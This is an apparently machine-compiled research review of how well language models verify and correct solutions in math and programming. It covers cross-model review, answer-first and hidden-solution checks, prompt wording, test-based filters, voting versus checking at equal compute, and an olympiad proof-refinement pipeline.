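Real drafts from a weak solver lowered scores in programming, and more so on harder problems. For GPT-5-mini, they lowered scores by 0.6 points on easy problems, 3.4 on medium ones and 5.1 on hard ones, compared with the empty draft. This is probably because a draft program contains many decisions that the rest of the program depends on, such as how to read the input and which data structure to use. A verifier that edits the draft tends to keep these decisions even if it would have made better ones itself. A multiple-choice draft contains only a short argument and a letter, which a strong verifier can easily discard.

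### Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewing each other's code

Both of these studies used fairly small models. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two much stronger ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting. Each model wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, then reviewed both sets of solutions once. The reviewing model was given the problem and the program and returned a final program, but it couldn't run code.

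| Solver | Verifier | Tasks passed | Repaired | Damaged | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

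No pipeline beat Claude working alone. Review by Claude raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 18.1 points, but that pipeline still passed two fewer tasks than Claude alone and cost nearly twice as much. GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own programs, so about 70% of the improvement from Claude's review didn't require a different model.

In the study, each verifier significantly changed the other model's score. GPT-5.5 lowered Claude's pass rate by 8.6 points. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the tests. The direction of review may also matter, but the evidence for this is weak. The two cross-model pipelines differed on only 18 tasks, with 13 favoring Claude as verifier and 5 favoring GPT-5.5. This difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.144 after correction for multiple tests).

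Some of the repairs had little to do with programming. In one, GPT-5.5 had put formatting marks around a correct program, so the grader couldn't read it, and Claude just removed them. Xiang and colleagues don't count repairs of this kind. If there were many, a small program that cleans up the output would provide part of the benefit at almost no cost.

### Other evidence from recent models

Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, found a similar pattern in four small commercial models, which they label Haiku-4-5, Haiku-5-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. The models answered and reviewed multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 80.3% of 1,000 test questions right alone, but GPT-5.4-mini was better at reviewing Haiku-5-5's answers. It raised Haiku-5-5's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.3%, while Haiku-4-5 lowered it to 76.2%. The two reviewers corrected similar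 numbers of wrong answers, 93 for GPT-5.4-mini and 98 for Haiku-4-5, but GPT-5.4-mini changed only 66 right answers to wrong ones, while Haiku-4-5 changed 122.

Haiku-4-5 changed too many answers, so anchoring can't be the problem. As with the close pairs of open-weight models, the difference was how many right answers the verifier left unchanged. Stand-alone accuracy did not predict this. Across the four possible solvers, choosing a verifier by its stand-alone score gave an average accuracy of 76.8%. Choosing by the accuracy of the reviewed answers on a separate set of questions, with the option of no review, gave 79.7%. But using one of the two best models for everything would have given 80.3%. Even the best verifier for each solver, chosen in hindsight, never beat that figure by more than one percentage point.

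Longer exchanges between models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models, drawn from a list that included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, discussed questions for four rounds and then voted. On four of five benchmarks, the team scored 0.5 to 2 points below its best member, which is within the noise for tests of 100 questions. On the fifth, a set of competition math problems, the team scored 63% and its best member 73.5%. The paper's headline shortfall of 6% to 41% looks much worse because it compares teams with a perfect chooser, which picks a correct answer whenever any member has one.

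When the researchers told the team which member was best on each question, it beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. A real pipeline doesn't have that information, since it comes from knowing the right answers. But as with the selector and JEV, a second opinion became valuable once there was a reliable way to tell whose answer to trust.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Zhang and Shrestha turned off extended thinking in all their main tests, and a model that reasons at length might be harder to mislead. They repeated two of the math pairings with thinking on for Qwen3-8B, the reviewer. When it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 93% of its correct answers on problems Llama got wrong, up from 77% with thinking off, and almost none of the answers it lost were replaced by Llama's. When it reviewed Qwen3-32B, which had thinking off, it lost 21 of 64 such answers, 14 of them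 by switching to Qwen3-32B's wrong answer, even though Qwen3-8B was the more accurate model with thinking on. In both pairings, accuracy after review was about 3 points below that of Qwen3-8B alone.

When both models in a pair had thinking on, the Qwen3 models solved 96% to 98% of the questions alone, and accuracy after review was within a percentage point of the stronger model's. These questions were too easy to show whether review can help strong reasoning models. The experiment with Claude and GPT-5.5 is better evidence of this, but it covers one pair of models and one kind of task.

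None of the verifiers in these review experiments could run code or look anything up. A verifier that can only read has no information beyond the question, the solution and its training, so it isn't surprising that it rarely does better than a strong model given the same question. A verifier that ran a test the solver hadn't run would have new information, and might then do better than the stronger model alone.

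Review by a second model doesn't save any calls to the stronger model, because these pipelines use both models on every question, whichever one reviews. Review could save money if the pipeline called the stronger model only on doubtful answers, or if checking an answer took much less effort than producing it. Neither was true here, because the verifier saw every answer and rewrote it in full. A program that took an agent hours to write, though, might be far cheaper to review than to write again.

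If the stronger model isn't available, review should be compared with using the best model that is. A developer who can use only GPT-5.5 would gain 12.9 points from self-review on the LiveCodeBench tasks, for an extra 12 cents per task. If the developer can also use Claude, having Claude solve the tasks would work better and cost less than having GPT-5.5 review itself.

Review is also somewhat useful as a hedge when nobody knows which model is stronger. The models in Zhang and Shrestha's pairs were about 10.7 points apart on average, so picking one at random would score 5.3 points lower than always using the better one. Randomly choosing which model answers and which reviews would lose only 2.3 points. But review would also more than double the cost of each question, and for models that far apart, a test on about 100 labelled questions would nearly always identify the better one.

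All these comparisons measure the quality of the pipeline's final answer. A pipeline that passes rejected answers to a person is meant to flag possible errors, which a single answer from the stronger model doesn't do. In that kind of pipeline, a second model could be useful even if it never improves an answer, provided it catches errors that another review by the stronger model would miss. Song's small test with planted errors doesn't settle whether it would.

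## How much does the design of the check matter?

In Zhang and Shrestha's main tests, a model reviewing another's solution often gave up a right answer after reading a wrong one. A better checking procedure might prevent this without a better model. Developers can change how the verifier tests an answer, what information it gets, how the prompt describes the task, and whether a program supplies evidence. Several of these changes make a verifier stricter or more lenient but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

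### Solving again or testing the answer

To check whether x = 3 solves an equation, a verifier can solve the equation again and compare results, or put 3 into the equation and see whether it holds. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, compared these two styles while developing a method that trains models to correct themselves. Three small models checked their own answers to 500 competition problems (MATH500), with these results on the first check of each answer:

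| Model | Recall, solving again | Recall, testing the answer | False rejections, solving again | False rejections, testing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 78% | 13% | 23% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67% | 70% | 10% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57% | 68% | 9% | 17% |

Verifiers that re-solved the problem leaned toward judging the solution correct. Ma and colleagues suspect that the solution they had just read influenced these verifiers more than it influenced those that tested it directly. The team chose direct testing for its method because the verdicts were more balanced.

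Greater balance didn't always make the verifiers more accurate, though. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but fell by 5.7 for Qwen2-7B. The change mostly made the verifiers stricter. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked 100 answers, 80 of them right, testing them directly would catch about two more wrong answers and reject about seven more right ones.

A prompt may not be enough to change how a model checks an answer. When Ma and colleagues told existing models to verify an answer without solving the problem again, the models tended to solve it again anyway.

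### Making the verifier answer first

Another design has the verifier write its own answer before comparing it with the solver's. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school math problems to produce answers that the same model would accept, and had the model judge the wrong ones. The verifier caught only 28% of them when told to recompute the answer and reject the solver's if uncertain, but 99% when told to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing. The solver's answer was visible to it both times.

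A verifier that first solves the problem itself accepts an answer only if it matches its own solution, so it approves a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. This method works only as well as the verifier can solve the task. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the math problems. On programming problems, answering first made a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

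Zhang and Shrestha got a much less encouraging result with the same kind of prompt. They tried it on four combinations of small Qwen and Llama models, testing each on 500 math or general-knowledge questions. On the 421 questions that only the verifier could solve alone, the verifier kept its right answer 231 times (55%) with this prompt, compared with 256 times (61%) with the ordinary review prompt. Final accuracy hardly changed, averaging about 3 points below that of the stronger model alone with either prompt.

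The verifier lost these answers before the comparison, because the solver's solution was already in its input when it wrote its supposedly independent answer. In the comparison itself, it kept its own answer in 143 of the 144 cases where that answer was right and the solver's was wrong. On the knowledge questions, the answer it wrote after seeing the solver's solution matched the one it gave when working alone only about 65% of the time. Across all four combinations, 479 of these answers differed from the verifier's solo answer, and 270 of those were the solver's answer. On the math questions, the verifier often didn't write its own answer at all.

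Zhou's questions were much easier for the verifier, which may be why an instruction was enough to keep its answer independent. On harder questions, the verifier seems to need a separate call to answer independently.

### Showing the verifier both answers

With a third call, each model can answer alone before the verifier sees both solutions. Zhang and Shrestha tested this design in the experiment described earlier, in which models favored their own answers. When the verifier was right and the solver was wrong, the pipeline kept the right answer about 78% of the time, up from 42% with ordinary review. But when the solver was right and the verifier was wrong, it kept the right answer only about 57% of the time, down from 86%.

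The value of the trade depends on whether the stronger model solves or verifies. With the stronger model as verifier, the three-call design scored 1 to 2 points above that model alone on questions that exactly one of the two could solve. Such questions made up roughly a quarter of the tests, so the gain over all questions was about half a point at most. With the weaker model as verifier, the design did worse than ordinary review. The selector, which needs no third call, beat the three-call design in both cases.

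*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows how a verifier's wrong answer can affect a system that selects programs for the verifier's approval. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for four small Python tasks, in 12 rounds of eight programs. Half of each program's score came from the verifier, Claude Opus 4.8, and half from visible tests. The two best programs in each round served as examples for the next. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

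One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. With an ordinary scoring prompt, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in the other scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), and the verifier cited the faulty line as a reason for giving it a perfect score. Gozel then had Claude Opus 4.8 solve the task before seeing any programs, then compare them with its own solution. The number of faulty programs with high scores fell to zero in both runs.

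On a duration-parsing task, the same change raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The verifier's own program accepted malformed input, so programs that shared the fault scored well. In one run, the final programs passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the verifier's solution. The other two tasks were too easy to show any effect.

Even the success on intervals may have involved some luck. When Gozel separately asked Claude Opus 4.8 to solve that task three times, it succeeded once. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, succeeded all three times, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it under the ordinary prompt. Gozel suggests running this kind of solving test before relying on an answer-first check. The test cost about 15 pence for the larger model.

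### Hiding the solution behind questions

Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) seeks independence differently, by hiding the solution from the verifier during part of the check. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the verifier reads the solution and writes up to five questions about facts or calculations the solution depends on. It answers each question in a separate call that includes the problem but not the solution. It then sees the solution again and judges it against these answers.

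The researchers compared this with ordinary self-review in eight open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of math, science and common-sense questions. Across all models, recall rose from 55% to 59%, and false rejections stayed at 11%.

That average combines large changes in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-14B approved almost everything when it could see the solution. With separate questions, it caught 52% of its errors instead of 21%, while its false rejection rate rose from 3% to 10%. The smallest Llama model had been far too strict. Its false rejection rate fell from 57% to 24%, but the share of errors it caught also fell, from 77% to 54%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was already good at checking and changed little.

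The switch from solving again to direct testing only made verifiers stricter or more lenient, but this design also raised balanced accuracy for six of the eight models, by as much as 12 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The effect on final answers was smaller. In a full correction system, the questions gave better results than ordinary self-review for six models, but the difference was statistically clear only for Llama-70B (3.3 points) and Qwen2.5-32B (3.0 points). For gpt-oss-20b, the questions made the result 3.7 points worse.

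The method is also expensive. Qwen2.5-32B generated about 4,000 tokens per problem for verification, while its first solutions averaged about 550.

The verifier writes its questions after reading the solution, so they can repeat the solver's mistake. In the prime-counting case, a verifier might ask how many primes are less than 31. The correct answer, ten, matches the wrong solution. Only a question about which primes have squares below 1,000 would show that the solution left out 31.

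*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the term "frame inheritance" for a failure in which a verifier adopts the solver's reading of the problem and checks the answer only against that reading. On ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids, frame inheritance accounted for 89% to 100% of the wrong answers that verifiers accepted.

### Marking the steps

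Tyen and colleagues showed that finding the first wrong step is hard for a model but makes repair much easier. Samanta and colleagues tried to make the search easier by having the solver write one step at a time, each in its own paragraph, with the software numbering the steps. If the answer is wrong, the model identifies the first faulty step. The system then discards that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what is left.

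For comparison, the researchers joined the same steps into continuous text and had the model quote the faulty passage word for word. They used the majority view of three Claude models to locate the first error. The model cut the solution before that error in 65.5% of attempts with numbered steps and 47.5% with continuous text. Models reached a right answer 2.7 times as often when the steps they kept had no errors.

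Much of the advantage probably comes from the form of the reply. A model can easily return a step number, but it often fails to copy a passage exactly. About 27% of the quotations were unusable, compared with fewer than 1% of the step numbers. When both replies were usable, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed to a place after the first error 25% of the time with numbers and 30% with quotations. None of the smaller models showed a clear difference.

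The final results fit this explanation. When the system had a perfect signal of whether each answer was wrong, and the model had up to ten attempts to fix it, the smallest Llama model, nearly half of whose quotations had been unusable, reached 57% with numbered steps and 45% with continuous text. Qwen2.5-32B, which quoted more reliably, reached 76% and 75%, respectively.

Without that signal, the model has to decide for itself whether its answer is wrong, and its judgments get worse as the loop continues. On first answers, ordinary self-review caught 55% of errors and rejected 11% of right answers. Over all the checks in the loop, it caught 76% and rejected 25%. This is partly a selection effect, because accepted answers leave the loop and the right answers that remain include those the model has already wrongly rejected.

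The system still repaired more than it damaged, correcting 10.8% of initially wrong answers and spoiling 3.9% of initially right ones. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any solver that was already right more than about 73% of the time.

### Requiring the verifier to show its evidence

Requiring a verifier to justify each judgment might also make it more careful. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* tested this with a fixed form that the verifier fills in for each candidate answer. The verifier names the solution's strategy, quotes the facts from the problem that the solution relies on, and marks whether the solution uses them correctly and whether the conditions for the strategy hold. It then calls the solution sound or flawed. The pipeline chooses an answer judged sound if there is one and otherwise keeps the most common answer.

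With gpt-oss-120b as verifier, the form raised accuracy above a simple majority vote by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 5.9 on MATH-500 and 3.5 on JEEBench, a set of questions from Indian engineering entrance exams. But accuracy rose by a further 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points when the same verifier reasoned freely about the same candidates instead.

The form made the verifier too strict on hard problems. It approved 87% of correct answers on GSM8K, 61% on MATH-500 and only 25% on JEEBench. The researchers couldn't establish why. The solutions it rejected on JEEBench were usually the shorter ones, which counts against the explanation that longer solutions give a verifier more to object to.

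Quoting the evidence doesn't ensure that a verifier uses it correctly, either. In one problem, someone earns $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. A solver checking its own work copied this condition word for word, then judged that a solution paying her for every mowing matched it.

The same experiment allows a rough comparison of changing the design and changing the model. When the small solvers used the form to check their own answers, accuracy fell 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points below the majority vote on the three benchmarks. Replacing them with gpt-oss-120b therefore raised accuracy by 8.3, 8.2 and 5.7 points, while replacing the form with free reasoning added 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2. The model mattered more than the design on the two easier benchmarks but less on the hardest. However, gpt-oss-120b is far larger than the solvers, and some of its advantage may come from solving the problems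 again.

No rule for acting on the verdicts could have rescued self-review here. On practice problems from GSM8K, an answer that three of four attempts agreed on was right 77.8% of the time, which is odds of about 3.5 to 1. An answer that only one attempt reached was right 9.7% of the time, or about 0.11 to 1. To justify choosing the less common answer, the verifier's approval must raise its odds by a factor of about 32. That factor is the share of right answers the verifier approves divided by the share of wrong answers it approves:

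strength of an approval = (1 − false rejection rate) / (1 − recall)

For the small solvers checking themselves, it was 1.6. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 47.5.

### Wording that invites fault-finding

Asking for an explanation and a correction can make a verifier reject more correct answers. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and faulty versions of short Python programs, which the models couldn't run. With one prompt, they asked only whether the program met the requirement. With the longest prompt, they also asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. In a later replication, the longest prompt raised the false rejection rate by an average of 18.8 percentage points, with increases ranging from 3.8 to 52 points.

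In the longer prompt, only a "no" leads to further work, so the request itself may suggest that something needs fixing. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) gives a similar explanation and proposes two prompts that don't ask for a correction. In one, the verifier lists everything the program must do, then checks each item. In the other, it describes the required behavior and the program's actual behavior separately, then compares them.

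The replication found a much smaller effect. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reused the programs and prompts with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and added Java programs. Under the original scoring, these models rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs with the longer prompt, versus an average of 60.7% in the original study. Since the scoring was the same, this difference must come from the models and how Farrag ran them.

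Many of the remaining rejections were justified. In MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, the released test code defined its checks but never ran them. Counterexamples also exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed Farrag's audit of the labels. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% for a plain verdict and 5.9% for the longer prompt.

The longer prompt is probably worth using when a person reads the result. Both prompts caught about 99% of the faulty programs, but the longer one also produced corrections, and 93% of those for faulty programs passed the tests. Farrag estimates that for 100 submissions, 10 of them faulty, the longer prompt would produce about two more false rejections and nine working corrections. Applying the corrections automatically is riskier, because some of the proposed changes to correct programs introduced failures. The programs tested were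 short, self-contained functions, so the rates may be quite different for large code changes.

Telling a verifier to keep a correct solution seems to matter less than expected, since Zhang and Shrestha's answer-first prompt dropped that instruction and didn't help. But the prompt also made another change, so the test doesn't isolate the instruction's effect.

A pipeline can also encourage fault-finding in one call and filter the results in another. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one component searches broadly for possible errors, and another takes a single proposed error and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The hypothesis is that judging one specific objection is easier than searching a whole solution for errors.

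### Evidence from outside the model

Running a program or consulting a database gives the verifier information that none of the designs described so far can supply. Farrag traces this approach in programming to CodeT (2022), which chose among candidate programs by running them on generated tests, and Self-Debugging (2023), in which a model examined the results of running code.

Outside evidence helps most when it settles the question directly, as the chemical database did in Polat and colleagues' study. In a 2026 code-review experiment cited by Farrag, Guo and colleagues gave six verifiers the official test results for a coding agent's changes. Five rejected fewer acceptable changes than they did with unchecked evidence, and two judged every change correctly. But in a study by Zhan and colleagues, also cited by Farrag, merely telling two models that all tests had passed had no significant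 effect on their verdicts.

Jin and Chen added a filter that uses tests to check the verifier's rejections. When the verifier rejects a program and proposes a correction, the filter runs both versions and can reverse the rejection, for example if the correction fails or behaves just like the original. In Farrag's replication, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections when it used the benchmark's hidden tests. Even with these tests, which a real reviewer wouldn't have, about two thirds of the false rejections remained.

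Tests can also give false reassurance. Almost any program would have passed the MBPP tests that never ran their checks. In Gozel's interval task, every program passed every visible test, because the only test of touching intervals used (1, 2) and (2, 3), which the right and wrong programs both merge. A tool also adds little independence to a verifier if the solver chooses what the tool checks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that in 35% to 70% of the cases in which verifiers accepted faulty code, they had run only test cases supplied by the solver or by a model criticizing it.

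Errors can also enter the evidence before it reaches the verifier. When Farrag first attached the results of running each requirement's examples, the evidence was incomplete or wrong for 389 of 1,036 programs, so Farrag had to repeat those reviews.

### The design choices compared

| Design choice | What it changed | Models | Did the effect carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the answer instead of solving again | Recall up 3 to 11 points, false rejections up 8 to 14 | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All three became stricter, but only two became slightly more accurate |
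| Answering first in the same call | Recall up from 28% to 99% on easy math; on harder questions, verifiers kept 55% of their right answers instead of 61% | Qwen3-4B; Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | No |
| Answering before seeing any programs | Faulty programs with high scores fell to zero on one task and rose on another | Claude Opus 4.8 | Only where the verifier's own solution was right |
| Showing both answers in a third call | Verifiers kept 78% of their right answers instead of 42%, but kept 57% of the solver's instead of 86% | 24 pairs of open-weight models | It helped only when the stronger model verified |
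| Answering questions with the solution hidden | Recall up from 55% to 59%, false rejections unchanged at 11% | Eight open-weight models, 3B to 120B | Balanced accuracy rose for six of the eight |
| Numbering the steps | Cuts before the first error up from 47.5% to 65.5% | The same eight models | Final accuracy rose most for small models |
| Requiring evidence in a fixed form | Accuracy 0.6 to 9.2 points lower than with free reasoning | gpt-oss-120b checking three smaller models | The form did worse on all three benchmarks |
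| Asking for an explanation and a correction | False rejections up 18.8 points in the original study and 2.2 in the replication with corrected labels | Five older and six newer models | The direction did, but the size did not |
| Using tests to overrule rejections | 62 of 195 false rejections reversed | Six newer models | It depends on the quality of the tests |

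## What do repeated checking and training add?

Every check requires at least one model call, which the pipeline could use for another attempt at the problem instead. A check is therefore worth adding only if it improves results more than extra attempts that use the same amount of computation.

### Voting over several attempts

The simplest way to use extra attempts is majority voting, or self-consistency, which returns the most common of several independent answers. It needs no verifier. It works because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so right answers match each other more often than errors do.

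Voting is less reliable when the solver keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the solver gets a certain question right 60% of the time and the pipeline is limited to six calls. It can vote over six attempts, or it can make three attempts, check each one once, and vote over those the verifier accepts (or over all three if it accepts none). As in the first example in this report, suppose the verifier catches 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and its verdicts are independent. If all the wrong attempts give different answers, voting over six attempts is right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for the plan with checks. If they all give the same wrong answer, voting over six attempts is right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for the plan with checks.

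Solvers repeat mistakes, especially on hard problems. On JEEBench, the hardest benchmark in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, when a small solver's four attempts agreed on an answer, it was wrong 46% of the time. A verifier can help more when the attempts disagree. Always picking a right answer when one of the four attempts had found it would have raised accuracy over voting by 6 points on GSM8K and 18 points on JEEBench.

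### Splitting a fixed budget

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting with checking at equal cost. The same model solves the problem S times and then writes V separate checks of each solution. The pipeline averages the V scores for each solution and returns the solution with the highest average. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost, measured in solutions, is

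C = S × (1 + λV)

The trained verifiers in the study could write checks twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. Generating one solution and checking it 32 times takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute, enough for a vote over 65 attempts.

Earlier studies had compared the two methods at the same number of solutions and left out the cost of the checks. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 checks per solution needed only a quarter as many solutions as voting did. When Singhi and colleagues counted the checks, it needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy. The figure of eight applies to this model on MATH, and other combinations gave quite different results:

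| Solver and verifier | Test | Compute needed to match voting | Compute needed to beat it | Improvement over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly doubled |

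The small improvements come from only a few problems. The MATH test had 128, so a 1.7% improvement is about two problems. The AIME 2024 result suggests that checks help most when the right answer is rare among the attempts. On MATH, too, checks helped most on the hardest problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30%.

Voting stopped improving at around 128 attempts, and beyond that point checking is the better use of a larger budget. Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a compute budget C between solutions and checks for Llama-3.1-8B. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, so a pipeline with ten times the budget should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

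These results may understate the value of checking, because the pipeline picks the solution with the highest score and ignores how many other attempts reached the same answer, which is the information voting relies on. A pipeline that combined scores with votes might need fewer checks.

### What makes a check cheaper or more useful

Singhi and colleagues tested models that check their own work, but a better verifier can change the result. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, free reasoning by gpt-oss-120b beat the vote by 5.6 to 12.7 points and added only 21% to 69% to the number of tokens. A fifth or sixth attempt would probably have added far fewer points, because the fourth had added only 0.6 to 1.4. But that study didn't include a vote over eight attempts or a test of gpt-oss-120b answering the questions itself.

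Token use stayed low partly because the pipeline called the verifier only when the attempts disagreed. On GSM8K, it skipped verification on 74% of the problems, which reduced the extra tokens from 168% to 44% for the version with a fixed form, which uses more tokens. On JEEBench, it skipped only 10%, and nearly half of the answers it accepted without verification were wrong.

Training the verifier also helps. In Singhi and colleagues' study, prompted verifiers needed up to 16 times as much computation as trained ones to reach the same accuracy. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared a trained verifier with voting over the same set of answers. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the verifier reduced the share of wrong choices from 24.7% to 3.1%. On GSM8K, the verifier chose correctly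 76.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% for voting, but when most of the attempts were right, it did worse than voting, at 92.7% compared with 99.7%. The comparison doesn't include the computation needed to run the verifier.

Changing what each check does can also save calls. *V₁* (2026) has the model compare solutions in pairs and rate both, choosing the pairs so that it doesn't have to compare every solution with every other. With the same total number of calls for solving and checking, this beat rating the solutions one by one.

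Whether two methods use equal compute depends on which tokens are counted. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a pipeline that checks the steps of a solution and withholds any answer it can't certify. On the science questions of GPQA, the pipeline used as many tokens as about 8 plain attempts when only the tokens the models wrote were counted, but about 19 when the tokens they read were included. A verifier reads far more than a solver, so counting only written tokens, as Singhi and colleagues do, understates the compute that checking uses. At matched budgets, the GPQA data didn't establish whether the pipeline or plain attempts worked better, or whether they were equally good.

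### The olympiad pipeline

Voting requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two valid proofs of the same theorem may look completely different, so a pipeline that writes proofs needs some other way to choose among them. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a pipeline for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for high-school students. One model does all the work, without tools or web search:

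1. The model writes a complete solution. The prompt puts rigor ahead of finding the answer and tells the model to admit it if it can prove only part of the result.
2. The model reviews its draft and improves it.
3. In the role of verifier, the model goes through the solution step by step and writes a list of problems. It must separate critical errors from gaps in the justification, and it must not fix anything.
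4. Optionally, another call reviews the list and removes mistaken objections.
5. The model corrects the solution. If it disagrees with an objection, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The solution then goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and gives up if serious problems keep appearing.

The second step lets the model reason for longer before a verifier checks its solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always used all of them on the first draft. Part of the pipeline's advantage may therefore come from longer reasoning, which a single call with a higher limit could also provide.

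The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had tested the same models by having each write 32 solutions to every problem and choose its best one for human graders. GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%.

The gap is large, but the two methods didn't use equal amounts of compute. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times per problem to get a correct solution, and they don't report how many. Gemini's first correct solutions to two of the problems also relied on hints about the method, although later runs solved both without hints by using more compute.

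MathArena provided better evidence by running the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition held after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd. Since MathArena ran the test, Huang and Yang could not have chosen the successful runs. However, the pipeline used far more computation than the model alone.

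Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, later tried a similar loop with a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on the same six olympiad problems, and counted the tokens:

| Method | Score out of 42 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13 | 129,000 |
| Loop with 12 checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Loop with checks of smaller and smaller parts | 22 | 985,000 |

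Twelve checks of the whole proof used ten times as many tokens and scored four more points. The loop gained six points on one problem and lost two on another, so the total depends heavily on luck. Both loops also fell well short of 35 points, the score for five complete solutions, probably in part because this team graded the final proof from each method, while Huang and Yang repeated their procedure until it succeeded. How often someone runs such a pipeline and who decides which run counts may matter as much as what happens inside the loop.

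### Why five passes are better than one

Repeated checks reduce the chance that a wrong answer gets through. If each check has recall r and the checks err independently, a wrong answer passes all k checks with probability (1 − r)^k. At 60% recall, 40% of wrong answers pass one check, but only about 1% pass five.

Right answers also have to pass every check, which happens with probability (1 − f)^k. With a 10% false rejection rate, only 59% of right answers pass five checks. If the solver is right 70% of the time and the pipeline withholds rejected answers, moving from one check to five raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 84% to 99% but reduces the share of answers accepted from 75% to 42%. The olympiad loop revises rejected solutions instead of withholding them, so false rejections add calls and sometimes lead to revisions that damage a valid proof. Step 4 helps by removing mistaken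 objections.

The calculation fails if the checks all miss the same errors. Suppose the verifier always catches 60% of the wrong answers and never catches the other 40%, because it misreads the problem in the same way each time. Five checks then have the same 60% recall as one. If the false rejections remain random, the extra checks remove more right answers but no more wrong ones, so the accuracy of accepted answers falls from 84% with one check to 78% with five.

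Real verifiers seem to lie between these extremes. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check 1,000 olympiad solutions that people had graded. One check of the whole proof had a recall of about 66% and a false rejection rate of 8%. They then had the model check the whole proof, each half and each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as any check found an error. Recall rose to 82% and false rejections to 15%. If the three levels had missed errors independently, at the rate of the single check, only about 4% of flawed proofs would have passed. The actual figure was 18%. (Short proofs got fewer checks, which may explain part of the difference.)

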